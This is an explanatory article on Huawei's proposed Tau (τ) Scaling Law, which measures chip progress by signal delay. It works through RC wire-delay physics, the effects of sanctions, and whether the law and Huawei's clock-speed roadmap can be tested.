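# Huawei's Tau (τ) Scaling Law: signal delay instead of transistor size as the measure of chip progress

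## What is the Tau Scaling Law, and why did Huawei propose it?

The Tau Scaling Law is a design principle for chips and computers that Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones, telecoms equipment and AI processors, announced in May 2026. Engineers who follow it aim to reduce τ (the Greek letter tau), the time signals take to get through a system, instead of the size of transistors, and they measure progress by that reduction.

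Like Moore's Law, the Tau Scaling Law is a pace of progress that an industry sets for itself and that physics doesn't guarantee. Huawei offers it to the whole industry as the successor to Moore's Law. The company also had a more pressing reason to look for a successor, because US sanctions had cut it off from the factories and machines that make the smallest transistors.

### What a smaller transistor used to buy

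A transistor is an electrical switch. A phone processor has billions of them, nearly always in a single layer at the surface of the silicon. A dozen or more layers of metal wiring, called the interconnect, sit above the transistors and join them into circuits. Factories build chips on wafers, silicon discs that usually measure 300 mm across, and cut each wafer into small rectangles called dies. The word "chip" can mean a single die or a finished package with several dies inside, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, explains in its 2026 study of Huawei.

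Lithography prints the patterns onto the wafer with light. A machine projects the image of a circuit layer onto a light-sensitive coating, and chemicals then carve that image into the material underneath. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre). The newest use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nm and can print in one pass patterns that take a DUV machine several passes. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines.

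Each generation of chip manufacturing is called a process node and has a name such as "7 nm" or "3 nm". The number once matched a length on the chip but is now a label. On a "3 nm" chip, the gates of neighbouring transistors are more than 40 nm apart. A lower number still means that more transistors fit into the same area.

Two observations explain why the industry cared so much about fitting more transistors on a chip. The first is Moore's Law. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, wrote in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he slowed the forecast to every two years. The second is Dennard scaling, which Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor *k* and lower its voltage by the same factor, the electric field inside it stays constant. The transistor then switches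 *k* times as fast on 1/*k*² of the power, and since *k*² as many fit into the same area, the heat per square millimetre does not change. With *k* at about 1.4, each generation could fit twice as many transistors into the same area and switch them 40% faster without producing more heat.

For decades, smaller transistors also made chips faster, and Huawei's argument starts there. In *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems*, the founding paper of the Tau Scaling Law, He Tingbo (2026) writes that users gained from small dimensions only because small transistors switched sooner, signals had less distance to cover, and data crossed fewer boundaries between chips. In her words, "Spatial scaling served merely as the instrument for compressing time." If that is right, engineers can work on reducing the time directly, and shrinking transistors becomes one method among several.

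This account leaves out cost. Moore's 1965 article was largely about how many components a maker should put on a chip to get the lowest cost for each, and a shorter delay does not by itself make a transistor cheaper. He Tingbo also credits the two-year doubling to that article, which gave a doubling time of one year.

### Why shrinking slowed

Dennard scaling failed first, around 2005, when chipmakers found that they could no longer lower the voltage in step with transistor dimensions, because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. After that, packing in more transistors meant more heat per square millimetre, so designers had to keep parts of the chip, known as dark silicon, switched off at any moment.

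The transistors themselves kept shrinking for longer. Manufacturers changed their shape, first wrapping the gate (which switches the transistor on and off) around three sides of the channel and later around all four. Beyond the 7 nm node, He Tingbo writes, the returns from shrinking flattened, for both physical and economic reasons. Electrons in a very short channel reach a top speed, so halving the channel's length now halves the switching time instead of quartering it, as it once did. The resistance and capacitance of the wires also account for a growing share of the delay. Masks, EUV machines and complicated design rules have pushed the cost of designing a 2 nm chip past one billion dollars. The cost per transistor fell with every generation for half a century, but it has stopped falling and is now rising at the leading edge.

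Few people in the industry would dispute that list, but her conclusion that the era of shrinking "has, in fact, concluded" is more contestable. Shrinking has become slow and expensive, but companies with access to the machines are still paying for it. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, aims to bring a 1.6 nm-class process into production by 2028 and a 1.4 nm-class one by 2029, according to Epoch AI.

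### What the sanctions took away

Huawei is not one of those companies. In 2019 the US government put Huawei on its Entity List, a register of organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. Huawei could still design its own phone processors, the Kirin series, and have TSMC manufacture them in Taiwan. In May 2020 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List* announced a rule against chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American software and technology. TSMC's factories depend on both, so the rule closed this route.

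TSMC had 120 days to finish its existing orders. That August, Huawei executive Richard Yu warned that "this year may be the last generation of Huawei Kirin high-end chips," Fortune (2020) reported. TSMC's president later confirmed to investors and reporters that shipments had stopped on 15 September, according to Caixin Global (2020).

Huawei resumed its Kirin line with a different factory. In September 2023 it released the Mate 60 Pro phone with a Kirin 9000s processor. The analysis firm TechInsights took the phone apart and found that Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker, had made the processor on a 7 nm process without EUV, as The Next Web's *Huawei’s ‘chip queen’ returns from seven years in the shadows* recounts. ASML cannot sell its EUV machines to China, so SMIC has to use DUV. SMIC has improved the process only slightly since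 then. techsoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* describes the SMIC process used for the 2025 processor, the Kirin 9030 Pro, as 7 nm-class and at the limit of what DUV can do.

Huawei's own figures show the effect on its phones. The top clock speed of its Kirin processors rose from 2.6 gigahertz in 2023 to 2.75 in 2025, a gain of about 6%. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC will not get beyond a 5 nm-class process until the end of the decade at the earliest, and that TSMC's best process will fit roughly twice as many transistors per square millimetre as SMIC's throughout that period.

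He Tingbo dates the search for another route to spring 2020, when the American rule came out. Her paper covers work "between May 2020 and May 2026", and in the speech that introduced the law she said, "Geometric scaling plateaued for us six years ago." "Geometric scaling" is her term for progress by making transistors and wires smaller. The words "for us" are probably the important ones, because they limit the claim to Huawei.

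Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, put it more bluntly, calling the law "the only path forward for Huawei to break the siege" in internal remarks that a state-backed newspaper published in July, as reported by Cao (2026) in *Huawei’s Tau Scaling Law*. Ren said that other manufacturers had several routes and that Huawei did not mean to disrupt or replace anything. His claim is much more modest than that of He Tingbo's paper, which proposes τ as the guiding principle for the entire industry and predicts that everyone will eventually have to face the same question. Given TSMC's current schedule, Ren's claim is easier to defend. Huawei needed a way to improve chips while its process node stayed the same, and it found one that other companies might also want.

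### The announcement, three papers and a phone

He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's semiconductor business, presented the law on 25 May 2026 in a keynote at the International Symposium on Circuits and Systems (ISCAS), an IEEE engineering conference in Shanghai. The speech drew attention partly because, as Cao and Deng wrote in the *South China Morning Post*, she had been out of public view since 2019. Investors welcomed the news, and SMIC's shares rose more than 18% that day, according to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026).

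In its statement on the speech, Huawei (2026) said that it had already mass-produced 381 chips based on the principle, and that by 2031 its best chips would have a transistor density equivalent to that of a 1.4 nm process. Fortune, which carried Bloomberg's report, reported the second claim as a plan to make 1.4 nm chips, although Huawei had promised only the equivalent density.

The technical case is in three preprints, papers posted online before other researchers have reviewed them, on a Chinese Academy of Sciences server called ChinaXiv. ChinaXiv's page *“韬(τ)定律”实现半导体领域新突破* (2026) lists all three and describes what is new in each.

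The May paper, posted on the day of the speech, sets out the framework and gives two worked examples. One is a phone processor in which Huawei spreads a single circuit over two stacked layers of transistors, a method it calls LogicFolding. The other is a set of techniques for moving data faster inside large AI computers. He Tingbo also lists what is still missing, most importantly design software that can treat a stack of dies as one circuit.

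On 3 July she posted a second version under the same title. It adds production data for the folded phone chip, more detail on how finely the two layers must connect, and engineering plans for the Kirin phone chips and the Ascend AI chips that follow. The yearly clock-speed targets up to 2029, which techsoda lists among the additions, were already in the May version.

In May, He Tingbo reported a 41% gain in power efficiency. The English abstract of the July version of He Tingbo's *A time scaling theory for multi-layer electronic systems* instead reports a 41% cut in power consumption at equal performance, which is a stronger claim. A chip that does 41% more work per unit of energy uses about 29% less power for the same job, while a chip that uses 41% less power for the same job does about 69% more work per unit of energy.

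Many engineers had said that a chip with two layers of transistors in the space of one should run hotter. In *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (2026), posted on 4 September, He Tingbo replies with power and temperature measurements from the phone chip's main, graphics and AI processors. She argues that a chip uses most of its energy to move data, so shorter wires save more energy than stacking adds. According to Chinese press accounts of the paper, cited in TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026), she also says that the wafer flatness, wafer alignment and design software needed for folding all require another three to five years of work.

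He Tingbo is the sole author of all three postings and gives Huawei as her affiliation, so the measurements are Huawei's own, of its own chip. ChinaXiv lists the May version as awaiting review, and for the first months outsiders had no chip to check the measurements against.

That changed on 7 September, when Huawei launched the Mate XT 2, a phone that folds in three, at an event in Guangzhou. The phone uses the Kirin 9050 Pro, which Xinhua's *Huawei unveils high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026) describes as the first high-performance processor with logic folding. (Huawei's papers call the same chip the Kirin 2026.) Huawei had last introduced a new Kirin processor at a flagship launch in 2020, with the Mate 40, the last phone from the years when TSMC made its chips. It released the processors in between with little publicity. By late October, Huawei was also applying the law to mobile-network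 base stations, according to DIGITIMES's *Huawei deploys Tau Law in base-station design* (2026).

The law goes by several names. "Tau" comes from the time constant τ, which engineers use to measure how quickly a circuit responds. In Chinese it is 韬定律, the Tao Law, after a character that sounds like the Greek letter and has an old meaning of strategy, or of hiding one's strength. "Her's Law" refers to He Tingbo. Fortune attributes that name to a Huawei statement, while China Daily's *HUAWEI Introduces Tau Scaling Law for Future Chips* (2026) credits her peers and colleagues. Some Western analysts write "He's Law", including Hutcheson (2026) in *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law*, who sees little new in the law.

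### Four places to save time

Huawei says it cuts delay at four levels, from a single switch that flips in about a picosecond (a trillionth of a second) to a data centre that takes a second to finish a job.

The lowest level is the device, meaning the transistor and the wires right next to it. Silicon Semiconductor's *Huawei outlines “τ Scaling” vision for the post-Moore semiconductor era* (2026) reports that the keynote gave strained silicon as one example. Manufacturers stretch or squeeze the silicon crystal slightly so that charge moves through it more easily. Intel was already doing this in the early 2000s, so the law covers established practice as well as Huawei's own inventions.

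LogicFolding is the circuit-level example. It lets a signal go straight up or down to the other layer instead of crossing a long stretch of the die.

At the chip level, a processor loses time whenever an instruction has to wait for its data. Huawei says it designs software, architecture and silicon together to prevent this. One of the tools He Tingbo names is the memory hierarchy, which places small, fast memories close to the processor and larger, slower ones further away.

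At the system level, where many chips work as one computer, Huawei's example is UnifiedBus. AI computers commonly use one protocol inside a box, a second between boxes and a third to reach the host processor, and each conversion between them delays the data. UnifiedBus replaces them with a single protocol, so a processor can read memory in another rack without conversion.

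## What is the time constant τ, and why do wires limit chip speed?

At the two lowest of Huawei's four levels, the transistor and the circuit, τ is defined exactly as resistance multiplied by capacitance, and it sets how fast a voltage can change. This definition is much older than Huawei's law. For a processor waiting for memory or a data centre working through a job, Huawei uses τ to mean delay in general, and no such formula applies.

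### Charging a wire

On a chip, a high voltage on a wire stands for a 1 and a voltage near zero stands for a 0. To turn a 0 into a 1, a transistor connects the wire to the power supply, and charge flows onto the wire until its voltage is high. The time this takes depends on resistance and capacitance.

Resistance, measured in ohms (Ω), is how strongly something opposes an electric current. The current through it equals the voltage across it divided by its resistance. Wires have resistance, and so do transistors, even when they are on. Capacitance, measured in farads, is the amount of charge it takes to raise a conductor's voltage by one volt. Any two conductors with an insulator between them have capacitance, so a wire has capacitance with the wires around it and with the transistors it feeds. Capacitances on a chip are tiny, so engineers measure them in femtofarads (fF, 10⁻¹⁵ farads).

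The lecture notes of TU Delft (2008) start with the simplest case, in which a transistor of resistance *R* charges a wire of capacitance *C* and the wire's own resistance is negligible. Call the supply voltage *V*₀. When the wire has reached a voltage *V*, the voltage left across the transistor is *V*₀ − *V*, so the current is (*V*₀ − *V*)/*R*. Dividing the current by *C* gives the rate at which the wire's voltage rises:

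d*V*/d*t* = (*V*₀ − *V*) / *RC*

The current is strongest at the start and weakens as the wire fills, because less and less voltage remains to drive it. For a wire that starts at zero, the solution is

*V* = *V*₀ (1 − e^(−*t*/τ)), with τ = *RC*

Ohms times farads gives seconds, so τ is a time. After one τ the wire reaches 63% of the supply voltage, and after three it reaches 95%. The next circuit reacts at roughly the halfway point, which comes at 0.69τ. For example, with 10,000 Ω and 1 fF, τ is 10 picoseconds (ps) and the halfway point comes after about 7 ps.

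For much of the switching time, a transistor lets through a roughly constant current *I*, rather than acting as a fixed resistor. The wire needs a charge of *CV*, so switching takes about *CV*/*I*. Since *V*/*I* is a resistance, this is another way of writing *RC*. The formula also explains the speed gains of Dennard scaling, because *C*, *V* and *I* each fall by the factor *k*, so *CV*/*I* falls by *k* as well.

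### Twice the length, four times the delay

Long wires have too much resistance of their own to ignore. Harris (1997) explains in *Interconnect RC* that a wire's resistance depends on the metal's resistivity and the wire's length, width and thickness. It rises in proportion to length and falls as the cross-section grows.

Capacitance also rises in proportion to length. Modern wires are taller than they are wide and run close together, so most of their capacitance is to the wires on either side. This sideways capacitance can exceed 70% of the total (Ho, Mai and Horowitz, *The Future of Wires*, 2001), and it effectively doubles when both neighbours switch the opposite way at the same moment. The same wire can therefore be slower in one clock cycle than in the next.

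If *r* and *c* are the resistance and capacitance of one micrometre (µm) of wire, a wire of length *L* has resistance *rL* and capacitance *cL*. Their product is *rcL*². Doubling the length doubles both the resistance and the charge that has to flow through it, so the delay quadruples.

The number in front of the product is smaller than 0.69, because the charge that fills the near end of the wire passes through very little of the wire's resistance. Guthaus, in *Interconnect*, gives 0.38 for resistance and capacitance that are spread evenly along the wire:

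wire delay ≈ 0.38 *rcL*²

A realistic wire resistance is 26 Ω/µm, which *Design Space Exploration of Backside Clock Meshes* (Ali, Khan and colleagues, 2026) lists for the middle layers of wiring in an open-source 2 nm design kit (the files that describe a manufacturing process to design software). For capacitance, *Repeaters in Wiring* (Khanna, 2021) uses a realistic 0.16 fF/µm in a teaching example. With these values, a 100 µm wire has a delay of about 16 ps, and a 200 µm wire about 63 ps.

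Huawei's first folded phone chip runs at up to 3.1 gigahertz, where each clock cycle lasts 323 ps. The shorter wire would use 5% of that cycle and the longer one 20%. A wire about 450 µm long would take the entire cycle by itself. Huawei's 7 nm-class wires probably have less resistance than those of a 2 nm process, so the example shows the scale of the problem rather than the actual delay in a Kirin chip.

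Delay depends heavily on which layer a wire is in. In the same design kit, wires two layers further down have a resistance of about 165 Ω/µm, and a 100 µm wire there would have a delay of 100 ps. Designers therefore put long connections on the thick wires near the top of the stack, although space there is limited.

### Why wires don't speed up when they shrink

Suppose engineers halve every dimension of a circuit. Each wire is then half as wide and half as thick, so its cross-section falls to a quarter and *r* is four times as high. The capacitance per micrometre hardly changes, because it depends on the proportions of the wires and the gaps between them, which stay the same. The wire is also half as long, so *L*² falls to a quarter. The factors of four cancel, so the wire's delay stays the same, but under Dennard's rules the transistors now switch twice as fast.

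The delay is worse for a wire that joins opposite sides of the chip if designers use the extra room for more circuits instead of shrinking the chip. The wire's length then stays the same while its *r* quadruples, so its delay quadruples.

Ho and colleagues projected wire delays from the 180 nm generation down to 35 nm. They concluded that wires which shorten with the circuit keep pace with the transistors or fall behind slowly, and that the serious trouble lies with the wires that cross the chip. Most wires on a chip are short, and a short wire's own resistance adds little delay. At the values above, a 10 µm wire adds only 0.16 ps. The delay in a short wire depends mainly on how long the transistor takes to charge the wire's capacitance, and that time falls as circuits shrink.

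The wires have since become much narrower, and copper conducts worse in a very narrow wire. Pan's *Interconnects in CMOS Technology* gives the resistivity of bulk copper as 1.7 µΩ·cm. An electron in bulk copper travels roughly 40 nm between collisions. The narrowest wires on today's chips are only 12 to 15 nm wide, so electrons also collide with the walls of the wire and with the boundaries between crystal grains. Copper also needs a barrier layer to stop it from spreading into the insulator, and the barrier takes up part of the wire's already tiny cross-section. Halving the dimensions now more than quadruples *r*, so even the short wires get slower.

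Slow wires negate the faster switching of the newest transistor designs, according to *Control of Cu morphology on TaN barrier and combined Ru-TaN barrier/liner substrates* (2024), a study of how copper settles on its barrier layer.

The chip industry already knew this when Huawei began its search in 2020. IRDS's *More Moore* (2016), part of the industry's shared technology roadmap, forecast that metal resistance would rise exponentially with or without copper. It also named reducing parasitics (the unwanted resistance and capacitance of wires and contacts) as the main way to raise performance between 2017 and 2024. Even CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, noted in its explainer on the Tau Scaling Law that chip designers have dealt with *RC* delay for decades.

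### Repeaters

Designers already reduce the delay in long wires by cutting each wire into pieces and placing repeaters, which are small amplifiers, between the pieces. Each repeater restores the signal to full strength and drives only the piece that follows it.

This works because wire delay grows with the square of length. If a designer cuts a wire into *N* equal pieces, each piece has 1/*N*² of the original wire delay, so the *N* pieces together have 1/*N* of it. Each repeater adds its own delay, so there is an optimal number of repeaters. Khanna finds that this is the number at which the repeaters and the pieces of wire contribute equally to the delay. The best length for a piece depends on the technology, not on the length of the whole wire. Doubling the wire's length therefore doubles the number of repeaters and the total delay, whereas the delay would quadruple without repeaters.

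Khanna calculates the delay for a very resistive wire, 1 mm long with 60 Ω/µm, and a weak driver. (The calculation uses 0.5, a common approximation, instead of 0.38 as the coefficient.) Without repeaters, the signal takes 8.8 nanoseconds (ns). Splitting the wire into ten pieces reduces this to 4.5 ns, and a hundred pieces to 4.1 ns. With a thousand, the delay rises to 5 ns because the extra repeaters add more delay than they save in the wire. Larger repeaters help much more, since wider transistors have lower resistance. With the best size and number of repeaters, the delay is 0.27 ns, about a thirtieth of the original.

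Repeaters take up silicon that could hold other circuits, and they draw power whenever the signal changes. By Khanna's formulas, the best design has about 70 repeaters on that single millimetre of wire, each nearly 60 times as wide as the smallest possible one. Charging the wire also takes energy in proportion to its capacitance, so a shorter wire saves power as well as time.

Repeaters also affect how much each improvement reduces delay. He Tingbo lists three ways to cut delay in a circuit: metals with lower resistivity, insulators that lower the capacitance, and shorter wires. She expects shorter wires to matter most, and the math supports this. With the best repeaters, delay is proportional to *L* times the square root of *rc*, so halving the metal's resistance cuts delay by only 29%, while halving the wire's length cuts it by 50%.

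The same formula means that shortening a wire reduces its delay less if the wire has repeaters, though. A 30% cut in length would halve the delay of a bare wire, but would cut the delay by only 30% in a wire that already has the best repeaters. So Huawei has to compare its stacked circuits with flat circuits that have repeaters.

### The critical path

A faster wire allows a higher clock speed only if it lies on a path that was limiting that speed. Processors store bits in flip-flops, circuits that take in a new value at each tick of the clock and hold it until the next. A signal travels from one flip-flop to another through wires and a chain of logic gates, which are small groups of transistors that perform operations such as AND and OR. (A logic gate is different from the gate of a single transistor.) A signal that leaves the first flip-flop at one tick has to reach the second before the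 next tick.

The slowest of these routes is the critical path, and it dictates the clock frequency, as *The Impact of TaS2-Augmented Interconnects on Circuit Performance* (2024) defines it. The clock cycle must be at least as long as this sum:

flip-flop delay + gate delays + wire delays + setup time + clock skew

Setup time is how long the signal must be stable before the second flip-flop can capture it. Clock skew is the allowance for clock ticks reaching the two flip-flops at slightly different times.

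The slowest path limits the speed of the whole circuit. Huawei's 2025 phone processor ran at up to 2.75 gigahertz, or 364 ps per cycle. To get to 323 ps, designers have to cut 41 ps from the critical path and speed up every other path that takes longer than 323 ps. They can remove gates, use faster ones, or shorten the wires.

The clock signal travels through wires, so wire resistance also affects skew. Ali and colleagues simulated this with a clock mesh, a grid of wires that carries the clock to all parts of a circuit. They moved the mesh from the front of the wafer to the back, where wire resistance is 3.5 times lower than in the front's middle layers. Skew fell from 15.3 to 6.8 ps in a small processor called Ibex, and by 45% on average across four designs. A reduction of 8.5 ps would be almost 3% of a 323 ps cycle.

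The longest wires often don't limit the clock speed. Ho and colleagues expected designers to allow several clock cycles for a signal to cross the chip, and to divide chips into modules that can tolerate this delay. The clock can then run fast, but the processor spends more cycles waiting for data. Huawei tries to reduce this delay at the chip level.

### How much of the delay is in the wires?

In the May paper, He Tingbo writes that the resistance and capacitance of local wiring "now exceed the intrinsic transit time by several factors". She presumably means the delay they cause, since resistance and capacitance aren't times. The intrinsic transit time is how long charge takes to cross a transistor with nothing attached to it. She gives no measurement of the ratio.

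Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide numbers for comparison in *CU-3D*. They laid out five circuits in full on a model of a 7 nm-class process, the class SMIC uses for Huawei. For the 20 slowest paths in the flat version of each circuit, they calculated how much of the delay came from the gates and how much from the wires.

| Circuit | Area (µm²) | Wires' share of delay | Wire delay ÷ gate delay |
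|---|---|---|---|
| AES (encryption) | 1,673 | 13.7% | 0.16 |
| s35932 (a standard test circuit) | 1,316 | 21.8% | 0.28 |
| Mini | 2,219 | 24.6% | 0.33 |
| Rocket (a processor core) | 5,971 | 36.0% | 0.56 |
| Ariane133 (a processor with 133 memory blocks) | 71,074 | 61.9% | 1.62 |

Larger circuits have longer wires, and the wires' share of the delay mostly rises with area. In four of the five circuits, though, the gates cause more delay than the wires. Even if the wires in the AES circuit took no time, the delay of its slowest paths would fall by only 14%. Wires cause more delay than gates only in Ariane133, where they take 1.6 times as long, well short of "several factors".

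He Tingbo's sentence can still be right, because a bare transistor is much faster than a working gate. Ho and colleagues criticised the same kind of comparison in 2001. A well-known graph in the industry's 1997 roadmap compared wire delays with a transistor delay of 5 ps, which makes almost any wiring look slow. An actual gate of that generation, driving four copies of itself, took about 90 ps under worst-case conditions.

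The table understates the effect of wires. A gate takes longer to switch when it has to charge a long wire, and Wang and colleagues count that extra time as gate delay, along with the delay from wiring inside the gate. Shorter wires would therefore reduce gate delay too. Wang and colleagues did not measure by how much, so the wires' true share of the delay is higher than these percentages by an unknown amount. He Tingbo's claim is plausible for a bare transistor, but it is a poor guide to how much faster a processor would run with shorter wires.

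## What does the law state, and can it be tested?

In the May paper, He Tingbo states the law in two short formulas. One describes what makes up the delay of a complete system:

τ = *f*(τ_transistor, τ_circuit, τ_chip, τ_system)

The four delays belong to Huawei's four levels, and *f* combines them in a way she does not specify. She adds that each level's delay consists of the delays from the levels below plus the time that level loses to organisation and communication.

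The other formula sets the pace:

τ(*n*+1) = τ(*n*) / α

Here *n* counts product generations, and α (alpha) is the factor by which delay falls from one generation to the next. Citing Huawei's production experience, she puts α at about 1.3 a year for phones and other devices with tight power limits, about 1.5 for safety-critical autonomous systems, and up to 10 for AI workloads.

At a rate of 1.3 times a year, a task that takes one second today would take 0.27 seconds after five years. It would take 0.13 seconds at a rate of 1.5, and a hundred-thousandth of a second at a rate of 10. She justifies the high AI figure by saying that throughput (the work done per second) "translates directly into economic value" there. That would give customers a reason to pay for such gains, but it doesn't explain how engineers could achieve them.

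Without *f*, nobody can calculate how much an improvement at one level helps the whole system. Suppose a job needs 6 milliseconds of computing and 4 of moving data. If the computer does one after the other, the job takes 10 milliseconds, and halving the time spent moving data saves 2. If it does both at once, the job takes 6 milliseconds, and the same improvement saves nothing. Real systems differ in this way. According to Silicon Semiconductor, Huawei used the keynote to describe AI training systems that overlap communication with computation, and systems for running finished models that put more weight on a quick response.

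### One unit for every team

The teams that build a computer usually measure their work in different units. Process engineers count transistors per square millimetre, circuit designers work in picoseconds, and network engineers in gigabits per second. He Tingbo argues that τ lets them all "debate the same quantity in identical units", and that an improvement at one level counts only if it shortens the delay of the whole system. Cao also sees this common measure as the theory's main value, because it lets a company compare, say, a faster data link with better chip packaging.

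She also intends the unit to guide spending. "The next dollar should follow τ, not nodes," she writes, so a company should invest in whichever level adds the most delay.

To find that level, companies would need new benchmarks. Standard ones such as SPEC for processors and MLPerf for AI systems were built to give a single score for each workload. She proposes "τ-profile" benchmarks, which would list the main delay at each level and how much further it could fall. The second figure matters because the largest delay may already be close to a physical limit. For example, light takes about half a microsecond to travel through 100 metres of optical fibre, and better electronics cannot shorten that time. Neither the May paper nor the September one includes such a profile for any Huawei product.

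A common unit of time also fits some goals better than others. She writes that τ governs both throughput and latency (the wait for a single result). But a company can double throughput by installing twice as many chips, without making any single job faster.

### What Dennard and Moore committed themselves to

He Tingbo calls τ scaling the first principle since Dennard's to give every level of a computer a shared target. Dennard's rules were far more specific and followed from physics.

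Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, divided every length in a transistor and every voltage by the same factor *k*. They also raised the concentration of impurities in the silicon by *k*. The electric field stays the same, so charge moves at the same speed as before. The current *I* falls by *k*. The capacitance *C* of the gate is proportional to its area divided by the thickness of the insulator under it, so it falls by *k*² / *k* = *k*. The switching delay *CV*/*I* therefore falls by *k* too, while the power per unit of area *A* does not change:

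(*V*/*k*)(*I*/*k*) / (*A*/*k*²) = *VI*/*A*

Dennard and colleagues tested their rules on real transistors. They made one set with a gate insulator 100 nm thick and another with an insulator one fifth as thick, at 20 nm. When they rescaled the voltages and currents of the smaller devices by five, the two sets of curves were very similar. The smaller transistors also turned on at one fifth of the voltage. They reported that one property did not scale, which was how sharply the current falls once the voltage drops below that level. Around 2005, the resulting leakage stopped chipmakers from lowering voltages further.

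The same formulas also show what happens when engineers break a rule. In an example from University of Notre Dame lecture slides, they shrink the transistor but leave the voltage unchanged. The power of each gate then rises by a factor of *k* while its area falls by a factor of *k*², so the heat per square millimetre rises by a factor of *k*³. If *k* is 1.4, that is a 2.7-fold increase in a single generation.

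Moore's Law has no such derivation, but it does specify a rate of doubling every two years, or 41% more transistors each year, which anyone who can count transistors can check. KrASIA's *Huawei proposes Tau Scaling Law to extend chip advances beyond Moore's Law* quotes He Tingbo as saying in the keynote that Huawei had taken three years to raise the density of its chips from 126 to 155 million transistors per square millimetre. That 23% gain is well short of the 183% that Moore's pace would have given on a chip of constant size.

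### What would count against the law?

Any two delay measurements satisfy the formula, because α is just the ratio of the old delay to the new one. If the delay in Huawei's next phone fell by only 5%, α would be about 1.05. If delay did not fall at all, Huawei could still point to a gain at some other level, since *f* doesn't fix how much each level counts. In *Cut Off From EUV By US Sanctions, Huawei Is Redefining Moore's Law*, Zafar quotes the chip analyst Ian Cutress, who complained that τ scaling "just encompasses everything".

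The published values of α could make the law testable, but He Tingbo doesn't say which delay they describe. On a phone, the delay could be a clock cycle, the time an app takes to open, or the wait for an answer from an AI model, and these can improve at different rates. She also doesn't show the data behind the 1.3. To test the law properly, Huawei would have to name a task, measure its delay the same way every year, and announce α in advance.

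Engineers can check one condition in her paper. Folding a circuit is worthwhile only if the time saved by shorter wires and a smaller area exceeds the time lost in the vertical connections. They can measure both times for a given circuit without knowing *f*. They can use the result to decide whether to fold that circuit, but not to predict how fast the industry will progress.

The law also doesn't cover power. He Tingbo writes that "τ is a time law, not a joule law," and a machine that runs ten times as fast on ten times the power still satisfies it. Dennard's rules covered both speed and heat. In the September paper, she predicts that the law's next decade will be judged by how little power the folded chips use rather than how fast they run.

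Her best result there shows that τ can be an awkward measure. The AI processor in the folded phone chip matches its predecessor's 29 trillion operations per second at a clock speed 63% lower. Each clock cycle lasts 2.7 times as long, but the processor keeps up because it has four large cores instead of one large and two small. Huawei slowed the circuits on purpose to save power, a sensible choice that she describes as spending the time that folding had gained. But someone who measured only the clock cycle would conclude that τ had got worse.

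### The clock-speed roadmap

The May paper's list of top clock speeds for Kirin phone processors is the closest thing to a forecast of τ. The last two columns below are derived from those speeds.

| Year | Processor | Top clock speed (GHz) | Gain over previous year | Clock cycle (ps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Kirin 9000s | 2.6 | – | 385 |
| 2024 | Kirin 9020 | 2.65 | 2% | 377 |
| 2025 | Kirin 9030 Pro | 2.75 | 4% | 364 |
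| 2026 | Kirin 2026 (sold as the 9050 Pro) | 3.1 | 13% | 323 |
| 2027 | Kirin 2027 | 3.39 | 9% | 295 |
| 2028 | Kirin 2028 | 3.71 | 9% | 270 |
| 2029 | Kirin 2029 | 4.0 | 8% | 250 |

In May, Huawei already had working silicon for the 2026 and 2027 chips, while the later two existed only as designs.

The jump in 2026 is much larger than the gains before it. Still, He Tingbo writes that the clock speed "returns" to 3.1 gigahertz, because Huawei's last TSMC-made phone processor ran at about that speed in 2020. Huawei therefore took the first six years of τ scaling to regain its 2020 clock speed.

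None of the yearly gains in clock speed comes near an α of 1.3. At that rate, 2.75 gigahertz in 2025 would become almost 7.9 in 2029, about twice Huawei's target. The planned clock speeds rise by an average of 10% a year, so reaching 1.3 would require about 18% a year from other improvements the law allows for, such as doing more work in each cycle, waiting less for memory, or spreading tasks over more cores. The May paper has no yearly figures for these, so the roadmap is not enough to confirm 1.3 or rule it out.

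Silicon Semiconductor reports a longer-term target of more than 5 gigahertz by 2031. The planned gains slow to 8% by 2029, but reaching the target would take about 12% a year after that.

Clock speed is also an imperfect measure of delay. A designer can put an extra flip-flop in the middle of a slow path so that each half fits into a shorter cycle. The clock can then run nearly twice as fast, but the signal needs two cycles to cover the same route and arrives no sooner. Raising the voltage allows a faster clock by speeding up the transistors, but also makes the chip produce more heat. A higher clock speed can therefore come from shorter wires, extra flip-flops or a higher voltage.

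The long-range forecast for AI computers is that "hardware integration" will grow more than a hundredfold between 2026 and 2035, or about 1.67 times a year. He Tingbo doesn't define the term precisely, but it concerns how much processing, memory, power supply and optical equipment engineers can fit together in a space. That makes it closer to the old measure of transistor size than to signal delay.

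The roadmap doesn't match the α for AI either. If delay fell tenfold each year, it would fall by a factor of a billion in those nine years. Integration would supply only a factor of a hundred, even if every doubling of it halved the delay. Yet 3D folding, which moves memory, power and optical links from the edges of a chip onto its surfaces, is supposed to be the main source of α from about 2030 to 2035. TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper* reports that the July version keeps this plan. The α of 10 may describe a recent burst of progress, but nothing in the roadmap suggests that Huawei expects to sustain it.

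### Do 381 chips bear the law out?

The main evidence for the law is the 381 mass-produced chips that Huawei says are "based on" it. He Tingbo writes that across them "the τ scaling thesis has held up", but she doesn't list the chips or give a general comparison of their delays with those of earlier designs. She supports the claim with the folded phone chip, the links inside AI computers, and a rise in transistor density that is partly forecast, since it runs to 2031.

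None of the 381 chips can be a LogicFolding phone chip, because the count stops in May 2026, when her table still listed the Kirin 2026 as working silicon and only the older processors as mass products.

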